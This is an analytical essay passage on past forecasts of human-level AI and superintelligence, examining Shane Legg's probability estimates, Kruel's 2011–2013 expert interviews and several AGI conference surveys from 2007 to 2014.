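The researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasts based on computing power in a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong. He argued that available computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. Hardware therefore seemed to explain more of the progress, and he thought forecasters should focus mainly on it while also modelling labour and time.

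Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave evidence from chess in the same discussion. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, it could have won at far less than a thousandth of the cost. By this test, hardware looks more important. But Christiano added that the old algorithms could hardly reach 2015 standards on any amount of hardware, so software looks more important when the goal is modern performance. This supports Shulman's claim that hardware matters, but also Yudkowsky's claim that forecasters can't simply extend one method into the future.

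Christiano also asked which alternative had done better. He thought forecasts resembling the biological ones had a fairly good record compared with other forecasts from the same period. In his essay, Yudkowsky offers no rival method for picking a year and says people should plan on two years' warning or less. That may be wise, but a government or charity still has to decide how much to spend on a risk that might arrive in 2030 or 2060.

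Yudkowsky's use of Moravec as his first example of a failed forecast drew a more specific complaint. Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo checked *Mind Children* and found that Moravec predicted machines would surpass humans in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038. If they are right, Moravec's forecast had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

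Later developments have supported Yudkowsky's view of the date more than his view of the method. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives Cotra's estimates for "transformative AI" as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that most of her disputed assumptions held up, including the idea that larger models would keep improving. But it no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, and it reports that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky had suspected that scaling up the GPT design of 2021 would stall at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have gone well beyond that level, but they have also changed their training methods, so this isn't a clean test of his guess.

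### Confidence about the outcome but not the date

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that he considered naming particular years harmful to clear thinking and had not tried to work out the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. But he admitted that his behaviour implied a year "well before 2050". This commits him to a better-than-even chance of human-level AI by 2050, but not to 90%, because he might have left a large share of his probability for later decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

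He is much more confident about the consequences of superintelligence than about when it will arrive. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and the title gives no date. Someone could be 99% sure that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone and only 60% sure that anyone will build it by 2050. Because the warning sounds so certain, readers may assume that Yudkowsky and Soares are equally certain about the timing.

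A belief of this kind can sharply lower a forecast of superintelligence that assumes human survival. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 90% chance by 2050, gives extinction a 90% chance if it comes, and expects nothing else to wipe out humanity. She then gives a 9% chance that superintelligence comes by 2050 and humanity survives, and a 10% chance that humanity survives without it. If she assumes survival, her probability of superintelligence by 2050 falls to 0.09/0.19, or about 47%. These numbers are illustrative and are not Yudkowsky's.

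| Chance of extinction if superintelligence comes | Credence in superintelligence by 2050, given human survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

All four forecasters in the table put the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at 90%. The more dangerous they think it is, the less likely they think it is to have come by then if people are still alive. It would therefore be wrong to describe someone with Yudkowsky's view of the danger as nearly certain of a singularity by 2050 "if humanity survives".

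On this view, if people are still alive in 2050, it will most likely be because nobody has built superintelligence, either because it proved too difficult or because governments prevented it. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he didn't see how any law he could reasonably pass would delay AI for very long. He and Soares now call for an international halt. Forecasters who think such a halt is more likely to succeed should be less confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2050, whether or not their forecasts assume that humanity survives.

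## Shane Legg and the interviews of 2011 and 2012

Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, Shane Legg published his probabilities. He gave a year by which he put the probability at 90%, conditional on survival. Legg is a computer scientist whose doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. He gave his forecast in 2011 to Alexander Kruel, a blogger whom IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* calls "a self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic".

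### Kruel's question and its condition

Kruel interviewed 37 experts, mostly by email. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) dates the series to 2011 and probably 2012, while Gyrodiot writes in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020) that it ran until 2013. Kruel asked the experts by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. In a note under the question in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he spelled out this assumption as "no wars ∧ no disasters ∧ beneficially political and economic development", where ∧ means "and".

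Like similar conditions in later polls, this one requires more than survival, since a long depression or a ban on AI research could violate it without killing anyone. Human-level AI might still arrive if the condition fails, because a war could slow research down or speed it up. Suppose someone thinks the condition has a 30% chance of failing, and gives human-level AI by 2050 a 90% chance if it holds and a 40% chance if it fails. Her overall credence is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 75%. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist whom Kruel interviewed, called the assumptions unrealistic because there would be disruptions. If he was right, everyone who answered was giving estimates for a world with unusually few disruptions.

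Several experts disliked the phrase "human-level". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, replaced it with the ability to do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Kruel later asked about AI that was roughly as good as humans, or unevenly better, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (*Interview series on risks from AI*). Legg answered the original version, though he thought "human-level" was rather vague.

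### Legg's two forecasts of 2011

Legg gave Kruel three estimates for human-level AI, all subject to Kruel's condition: a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2050 estimate just reaches high confidence.

Legg stated his view differently in a blog post on 31 December 2011. He wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Dwarkesh Patel read the passage back to him in a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

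A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can be very long. The long tail pulls the mean (the average) later than the mode (the single most likely value), and the two values together fix the whole distribution. If the bell curve has centre μ and standard deviation σ, then

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) and mode = e^(μ − σ²), so mean/mode = e^(1.5σ²).

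Legg's two dates are enough to work out the rest:

1. Counting from 2011, the mean is 17 years and the mode is 14 years. The variance σ² is therefore ln(17/14)/1.5, or about 0.13, and σ is about 0.36.
2. The centre μ is ln 17 − σ²/2, or about 2.77. The 50% point is e^2.77, or about 16 years, which falls in 2027.
3. The 90% point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. That gives about 25 years, so the 90% year is 2036.
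4. The year 2050 is 39 years away, and ln 39 is about 3.66. This is 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability of human-level AI by 2050 is about 99%.

The starting year makes little difference. Legg says he first formed this view around 2001. Counting from then, the probability reaches 90% in 2038, and the probability for 2050 is still about 99%.

An earlier report of Legg's forecast supports the narrow spread. Al Fin (2009) wrote in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and mode, counted from 2009, puts about 87% of its probability between those years. Legg had therefore stated something close to this spread himself, but the 99% for 2050 comes from the calculation, and he may never have worked it out.

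### Why his direct answer was more cautious

The two forecasts match on 2028 but differ on how late human-level AI could plausibly be. The 90% year is 2050 in Legg's answer to Kruel and 2036 in the other forecast. Legg can't simply have changed his mind during 2011, because he said in December that his forecast was unchanged. The conditions don't explain the difference either, because Kruel's was more demanding and should have made Legg more confident.

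Part of the difference may come from Legg using the word "mean" loosely. He gave Kruel 2028 as his 50% year, which is the median of a distribution, and he has described 2028 as a 50% date ever since. If he also meant the median in December, the distribution is wider.

| Forecast | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Kruel | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | 90% |
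| Log-normal, mean 2028, mode 2025 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 | 99% |
| Log-normal, median 2028, mode 2025 | 2021 | 2028 | 2041 | 97% |

This closes only about a third of the gap. Legg's answers to Kruel are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011, each a little more than twice the one before. They also fit a log-normal distribution closely, but with a σ of about 0.67, nearly twice the December figure.

A better explanation may be that a summary distribution describes when AI will arrive if the forecaster's theory is roughly right. A forecaster who has to name a 90% year must also allow for the theory being wrong. Suppose Legg was 90% sure of his theory, and gave human-level AI a 99% chance by 2050 if it was right and a 5% chance if it was wrong. His overall credence would be 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 90%, which is what he told Kruel. This is a guess, since Legg doesn't seem to have explained the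 difference.

Legg's answer to Kruel is probably the better guide to his confidence, because in it he named a 90% year directly. That answer implies he was highly confident of human-level AI by 2050, but only the December distribution implies he was nearly certain.

### What he did not claim

Kruel also asked how likely a human-level machine was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no probabilities. He suspected that the people who built the machine would first scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that it would then be likely to improve itself. He wrote that the speed "Could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

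His high confidence therefore doesn't extend to a singularity. His answer to Kruel gave human-level AI a 90% chance by 2050, so any doubt about superintelligence, or delay in reaching it, puts the chance of a singularity by then below 90%. The December distribution leaves slightly more room for doubt. If human-level AI has a 99% chance by 2050, he would need to be about 91% sure that superintelligence and an unforeseeable transformation would follow in time. He is unlikely to be that sure, since he says "We just don't know" about the speed of self-improvement.

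Legg would also have given less than 90% on the simpler condition that humanity is still alive in 2050. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". If those figures applied to all human-level AI and nothing else threatened humanity, his 90% would fall to between 82% and just under 90%, given survival.

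### His forecast since 2011

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He still had not changed his mind. His forecast and Kurzweil's are therefore not independent evidence.

Legg built a different argument on what he took from the book. He told Patel he accepted that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. This growth would increase the value of algorithms that could use large amounts of both, so researchers would probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make data and computing power more valuable and attract more investment. He calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead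 eventually to AGI.

In 2009 Legg thought that hardware would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models that could do the job of the brain's cortex. Al Fin objected that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so researchers would have no working example to copy and would probably take longer. Today's AI systems have made Legg's route look much more promising than it did in 2009. They learn from enormous amounts of data, and Legg told Patel that training on more than a human lifetime's worth was already possible.

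His shorter-term forecasts were a little early. In December 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Readers who later looked for one pointed to DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handled images, video games and actions and came out in 2022, about three years later than he had forecast.

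Legg repeated his 2028 date to Patel, but he stressed that it was "just a 50% chance" and said he would not be surprised if AGI hadn't come by then. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He would accept a machine as AGI if it passed a very broad set of tests and people who deliberately looked for gaps in its abilities could not find any.

His estimate was still 50% in December 2025, when, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, he appeared on a Google DeepMind podcast with Hannah Fry. By then he had divided the goal into stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he saw a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would follow three to six years later and cover the whole range of human thought, including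 exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Artificial superintelligence comes after that on his scale.

A 50% chance by 2028 is a more optimistic forecast after 2025 than it was in 2011. Legg's December 2011 distribution gave human-level AI a 57% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, including a 36% chance by the end of 2025. Once 2025 had passed without it, the chance of its arriving by 2028 should have fallen to (57 − 36)/(100 − 36), or about 33%. The wider distribution that fits his answers to Kruel gives about 19%. By staying at 50%, Legg either became more optimistic because of recent progress or applied the number to an easier target, as "minimal AGI" may be a lower bar than what he had in mind in 2011.

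The difference between minimal and full AGI also matters for the 2050 question. If "human-level" in 2011 meant what he now calls minimal AGI, and full AGI takes another three to six years, then his answer to Kruel implies a 90% chance of full AGI by some year between 2053 and 2056. The December distribution implies the same chance by some year between 2039 and 2042. We can't tell from his 50% estimate for 2028 which is closer to his present view. He seems to accept the singularity idea's claim about foresight, because he told TIME that people with only human intelligence would find it hard to know what a superintelligence would bring about.

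### The other interviewees

Twenty of Kruel's interviewees gave a year for each of the three probabilities. AI Impacts reports their median answers as 2025 for 10%, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Legg's dates were seven years earlier than the median at 50% and twenty years earlier at 90%. The table shows his answers alongside those of ten others, with their views of what would follow. Tim Finin answered in years from the time of the interview, so his dates are approximate.

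| Interviewee | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | After human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Superhuman AI immediately |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | AI will never be much better than people at predicting everyday events |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | Going further is an economic problem, not a technical one |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | AI could go vastly beyond human level |
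| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | Very fast progress, or none |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | More capable AI, but not incomprehensible |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | Less than a 1% chance of a rapid rise to superintelligence |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 90% chance of superintelligence within five years |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | Improvement at the pace of Moore's law, as a "wild guess" |
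| Tim Finin | 2032 | 2112 | 2212 | 1% chance of superintelligence within five years |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | A singularity if the AI comes from design breakthroughs, but perhaps not if it copies a brain |

Six of these eleven gave a 90% year of 2050 or earlier. At most ten of the full twenty could have done so, because the median 90% year was 2070 and the median of twenty answers lies halfway between the tenth and the eleventh. Assuming that all eleven in the table are among the twenty, between six and ten of the twenty (30% to 50%) were highly confident of human-level AI by 2050 if things went well.

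Far fewer were highly confident of anything like a singularity. Of the six, Loosemore clearly was, since he expected superhuman AI as soon as human-level AI existed. Hall came close. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he suggested making 20,000 copies of a human-level AI and organising them like a large technology company, and he thought self-improvement to a superhuman level would probably be trivial by 2050. Ozkural said only that AI could go that far. Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, put 90% on human-level AI by 2050 but thought people would always do some tasks better and that AI would not become completely incomprehensible. Anderson gave an even earlier date but ruled out the kind of superiority that most accounts of a singularity require.

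Nilsson, by contrast, was 90% sure that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within five years, but gave human-level AI only a 50% chance by 2050, so his credence in superintelligence by 2050 was below 50%. Loosemore, the most confident of all, gave human-level AI a 90% chance by 2025. At the end of 2025, Legg still thought that even minimal AGI was probably about two years away.

The people who didn't give all three dates mostly sounded more doubtful than those who did. Peter Gacs gave only a 90% estimate, which was at least 80 more years. Michael Dyer thought Kurzweil's date was at least 50 years too early. John Tromp expected computers to master only specialised tasks during his lifetime, and wouldn't predict more than about 40 years ahead. None of the three can have given human-level AI a 90% chance by 2050. Pat Hayes rejected the question because he thought it made no sense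 to place intelligence on a single scale, and Hector Levesque answered "No idea." Only six to ten of the 37 interviewees (16% to 27%) gave all three dates and put the 90% year at 2050 or earlier.

Kruel's choice of experts also affected the result. He said he wrote to researchers with many citations or a good reputation, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", people his readers suggested, and a few who asked to take part. This brought in many researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median 50% year is 2031 for the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed and 2062 for the other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known more about the problem, but, like Goertzel, they had chosen a field that attracts optimists. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that this kind of selection makes experts'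 forecasts too early, apparently by decades.

The interviews are better evidence about AI researchers than about futurists. AI Impacts classified 27 of the participants, including all twenty who answered in full, and counted 23 as AI researchers and only one as a futurist. Legg and Hall would also count as futurists under a broader definition that doesn't depend on profession, and both gave at least a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

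## Surveys of AGI conferences and futurist communities, 2007 to 2014

Kruel chose his interviewees individually, but other pollsters of the period put similar questions to whole audiences, mostly at conferences on AGI or its consequences. Attendees usually take the prospect of human-level AI seriously, and many are trying to build it. If near-certainty about a singularity before 2050 was common beyond a few well-known writers, it should appear in these polls.

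The pollsters asked when human-level AI would arrive, and some also asked about machines that go beyond that level, but none asked about a singularity by name.

### Polls that asked only for a date

In August 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein, who worked for the AI company Novamente and for the Singularity Institute, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and received 888 answers. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind and reports that roughly half gave a date before 2050. Klein did not ask for probabilities or tell respondents to assume that humanity would survive.

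His poll can still set an upper limit on the share of respondents who were highly confident. Someone who gives the event a 50% chance by 2070 can't also give it a 90% chance by 2050. If the respondents named the year by which they gave the event a 50% chance, about half of them were not highly confident that it would come before 2050. The other half could have given that any probability above 50%.

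James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled participants of the AGI-11 conference by email in 2011. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that they offered five answers: before 2030, 2030 to 2049, 2050 to 2099, after 2100, and never. Sixty of the more than 200 people registered replied. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100.

The people who chose "before 2030" expected AGI at least twenty years before mid-century, so many of them may have been highly confident of AGI by 2050. Legg, for example, gave Kruel a 50% year of 2028 and a 90% year of 2050, so he would have chosen "before 2030" and only just reached high confidence for 2050. But Barrat and Goertzel asked about AGI "however I define it", so two people who gave the same answer could have been thinking of very different machines. Several respondents also complained about the limited choice of answers.

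### Polls that asked for a 90% year

Three polls asked for probabilities, so their results can be used to test directly for high confidence. In the poll with the clearest result, no respondent was highly confident of any year before 2050.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, surveyed participants at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 January 2011. They asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". They defined it as a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

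Thirty-five people, about 41% of the participants, returned forms. Two implied that human-level AI was impossible, and three gave it an eventual chance of between 50% and 90%, so these five had no year by which they considered it 90% likely. The other 30 answered as follows.

| Probability of human-level AI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
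| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The earliest year by which any respondent thought human-level AI was 90% likely was 2050, and about three-quarters of those who named such a year chose 2100 or later. Someone who chose 2050 would only just count as highly confident of human-level AI by mid-century. To be highly confident of a singularity by then, that person would also have to be certain that superintelligence and a transformation of human affairs would follow in the same year. So this poll contains no clear case of the high confidence in a singularity that people attribute to futurists, even though its question excluded catastrophes.

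On average, the respondents rated their earlier interest in the subject close to "minor research focus / sustained study", the fourth of five levels. They were also cautious about a much nearer event, the match a month later between IBM's Watson computer and the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson won, but the respondents' median estimate of its chance of winning had been 64.5%, and the highest had been 90%.

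Sandberg wrote on his blog, in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), that such a small, self-selected group proves nothing in particular. The report adds that some participants had come in groups and presumably shared views, so the 35 answers were not fully independent. But if most of the audience had been nearly certain of a date before 2050, even a poll this small would very likely have shown it.

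AGI researchers had given somewhat earlier dates two years before. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants in the AGI-09 conference in Washington, conducted in March 2009. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as PhD students, and most of the others led or did research in companies or independent organisations. All but four were actively working on AI.

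The survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing schoolwork as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and going beyond human level. Sandberg and Bostrom give the median answers for the first three.

| Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
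| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The median respondent was not highly confident of reaching any of these milestones by 2050. A straight line between the 50% and 90% years puts the chance by then at about 61% for the Turing test and 54% for Nobel-quality science. It was also unclear what counted as passing the Turing test. When some participants asked which version was meant, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* suggests that the organisers meant a test of normal social conversation, which a machine might pass while still unable to do most human work.

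The answers about superhuman AI are the most relevant to a singularity. The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come after the other milestones or at the same time, so no respondent's year for it should be earlier than their year for Nobel-quality science. If they kept to that order at each probability, the median year for a 50% chance of superhuman AI was 2045 or later, and the median year for a 90% chance was 2100 or later. In that case, at least half of these researchers, who had chosen to work on AGI, were not highly confident that superhuman AI would come before the end of the century.

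Five of the 21 predicted superhuman AI within 20 years, or by about 2029, according to destinyland's Slashdot item *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* In a blog post about the survey, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) counts 15 who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, but notes that a significant share answered "never", especially for superhuman AI. A reporter who quotes only the people with very short forecasts will therefore make such an audience sound much more confident than it is.

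### Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked similar questions of four groups, which makes it possible to compare AGI enthusiasts with other people who know the field:

- Participants of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence.
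- Participants of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, most of them senior technical researchers.

Müller and Bostrom avoided the words "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" because they expected them to provoke resistance or associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should have made clear what "most professions" meant. A machine that could do hundreds of specialised office jobs but couldn't cook,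 clean or drive might be able to do most kinds of job but not the jobs that most people have.

Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes more scenarios than Sandberg and Bostrom's condition did, because a long war or depression could badly disrupt science without being a global catastrophe that halts progress. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

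| Group | Replies | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

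Even the AGI group's median year for 90% confidence was 2065, fifteen years too late to support the claim about futurists. The median was 2070 for both the most-cited authors and Kruel's interviewees. The AGI group's median year for 50% confidence was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, but at 90% the gap was only five years. By this measure of high confidence, the enthusiasts hardly differed from the leading figures in ordinary AI research.

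The medians slightly overstate the respondents' confidence, because Müller and Bostrom left out of the averages the 28 people (16.5%) who ticked "never" for the 90% year. If all 170 respondents answered the question, 142 named a year, and at least 71 of them named 2075 or later. With the 28 who ticked "never", that makes at least 99 people (58%) who were not highly confident of human-level AI before 2075. So at most 42% were highly confident that it would come before 2075, and the share who were highly confident that it would come before 2050 can't have been larger.

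Only seven people (4.1%) ticked "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely. So many doubters still thought human-level AI more likely than not, but would not give it a 90% chance by any date.

This poll's 90% year was 75 years earlier than Sandberg and Bostrom's, but the different definitions probably explain part of the gap. A machine could do most jobs as well as a typical worker without the scientific creativity that the 2011 survey's definition required. The later poll was therefore about a milestone further short of a singularity, so its earlier dates don't show that opinion had moved much in two years.

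Respondents could also add comments, which varied as much as the dates. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Bart Selman writes that large data sets, cheaper processing power, better sensors and AI techniques together seemed to be speeding up progress. Benjamin Kuipers, also a computer scientist, still considers the computational study of the mind promising after about sixty years, but points to the "unknown unknowns".

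### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions afterward. The median estimates were 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty years.

The four groups disagreed much more about whether superintelligence would follow human-level AI than about when human-level AI would arrive. The AGI group differed from the others mainly in expecting superintelligence to follow. It put the chance of this happening within thirty years of human-level AI at 90%, while the most-cited authors put it at 50%.

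The AGI group's answers can be combined into a rough limit on its credence in superintelligence by 2050:

1. The group gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2065. On a straight line between those points, the chance rises by 1.6 percentage points a year and reaches 66% in 2050.
2. It gave superintelligence a 90% chance within thirty years of human-level AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.66 × 0.90, or about 59%.

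This figure is too high for 2050 because the thirty years begin only when human-level AI arrives. If that happens in 2045, the thirty years last until 2075, and the calculation counts superintelligence in 2070 as a success. A better estimate allows for the time left before 2050 in each possible year of arrival, t:

P(superintelligence by 2050) = Σ P(human-level AI arrives in year t) × P(superintelligence follows within 2050 − t years).

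If the chance rises steadily between two and thirty years, the answers for those two points give the second factor. The total for the AGI group is about 37%. The table shows the same calculations for everyone. Its last column also assumes that the first 10% of the probability for human-level AI is spread evenly between the time of the survey and the 10% year.

| Group | Human-level AI by 2050 | Superintelligence within 30 years of it | Product of the two | Superintelligence by 2050, allowing for the wait |
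|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 66% | 90% | 59% | 37% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 53% | 60% | 32% | 19% |
| Greek AI association | 50% | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 50% | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| All | 61% | 75% | 46% | 29% |

Strictly speaking, medians can't be multiplied this way, because the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 20%, 60% and 90%, and their answers about superintelligence are the same three numbers in some order. The product of the medians is 60% × 60%, or 36%. If the first person answers 20% both times and the other two swap numbers, the combined probabilities are 4%, 54% and 54%, with a median of 54%. If the first two swap numbers and the third answers 90% both times, the combined probabilities are 12%, 12% and 81%, with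 a median of 12%.

The straight line is another simplification. A log-normal curve like the one Legg used, fitted to the AGI group's 50% and 90% years, puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at about 73% and raises the product to 66%. Other reasonable choices would change the numbers by similar amounts. None of these changes brings the typical AGI participant close to 90%, but medians don't show individual views, and someone who expected human-level AI in the 2020s and superintelligence within a few years of it could have been that confident.

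All these figures also assume that science continues undisturbed, so overall credences would be lower. Assuming instead that humanity is still alive in 2050 doesn't raise them if human-level AI is the main danger. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance that the long-run outcome of human-level AI would be extremely bad, which the question described as an existential catastrophe. If every such catastrophe killed everyone before 2050, which is an extreme assumption, the group's credence given human survival would fall from the estimated 37% to about 31%.

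### Less sympathetic audiences

The AI@50 conference of July 2006 marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name. Its audience included many prominent AI researchers, every living participant of the original workshop, and graduate students. The organisers asked them to vote electronically on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said it would never happen. Only 23 (19%) expected it by 2056, so no more than about a fifth could have been highly confident that it would happen before 2050.

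The wording invited late answers. "Every other aspect" of intelligence could include humour or emotion, which a machine might not need to do most jobs. On the same day, the organisers asked when scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. This time 46% of the 110 voters said within 50 years and only 14% said never. It seems odd to expect that knowledge so much sooner than the simulation itself. Many people were probably reacting to the word "every", though some may have doubted that anyone would use the knowledge.

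The contrast with the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 shows how much such results depend on the question and on who answers. Both groups included many established AI researchers. The 2013 group gave a median 50% year of 2050, while four-fifths of the earlier audience placed the earliest possible date after 2056 or ruled it out. Seven years of progress may have changed some minds, but the 2013 survey also used an easier definition, and most of those invited didn't reply.

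Enthusiasts for new technology didn't always predict early dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists a 2005 poll by William Bainbridge of 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies", the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Their median date for having the knowledge and computing power to build machines equivalent to the human brain was 2085. In a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists gave a median of 50 years, or about 2022, for human-level AI.

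From about 2012, Robin Hanson asked some ten AI experts how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. About half said between 5% and 10%, and only one of the six who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. At 10% every twenty years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years. Experts know more about their field's past than its future, so these answers may rest on better knowledge than forecasts do. But the sample was tiny, and the extrapolation assumes steady progress, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

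### Who ran the polls and who answered

People with a stake in the subject ran nearly all the polls of sympathetic audiences. Goertzel, who was building an AGI, helped run the polls at AGI-09 and AGI-11. Bostrom helped run the 2011 and 2012–2013 polls while heading an institute that studied the risks of superintelligence. The AGI-09 respondents also had to give their names, which could have discouraged some from expressing doubts about a field in which they hoped to make a career.

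The organisers drew more cautious conclusions than their positions might suggest. In *How long until human-level AI?*, their 2011 journal article on the AGI-09 survey, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel concluded only that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to measure opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions. They also noted that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. The overall median in their own survey, 2040, was 27 or 28 years ahead.

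That overall median depends heavily on answers from people who already knew the pollsters. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers and the Thessaloniki group, whose conference Müller had organised, supplied 43, which together make up 68% of the total. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once in each, so fewer than 170 individuals may have taken part. Weighting the four groups equally by averaging their medians gives 2047 for the 50% year and 2077 for the 90% year.

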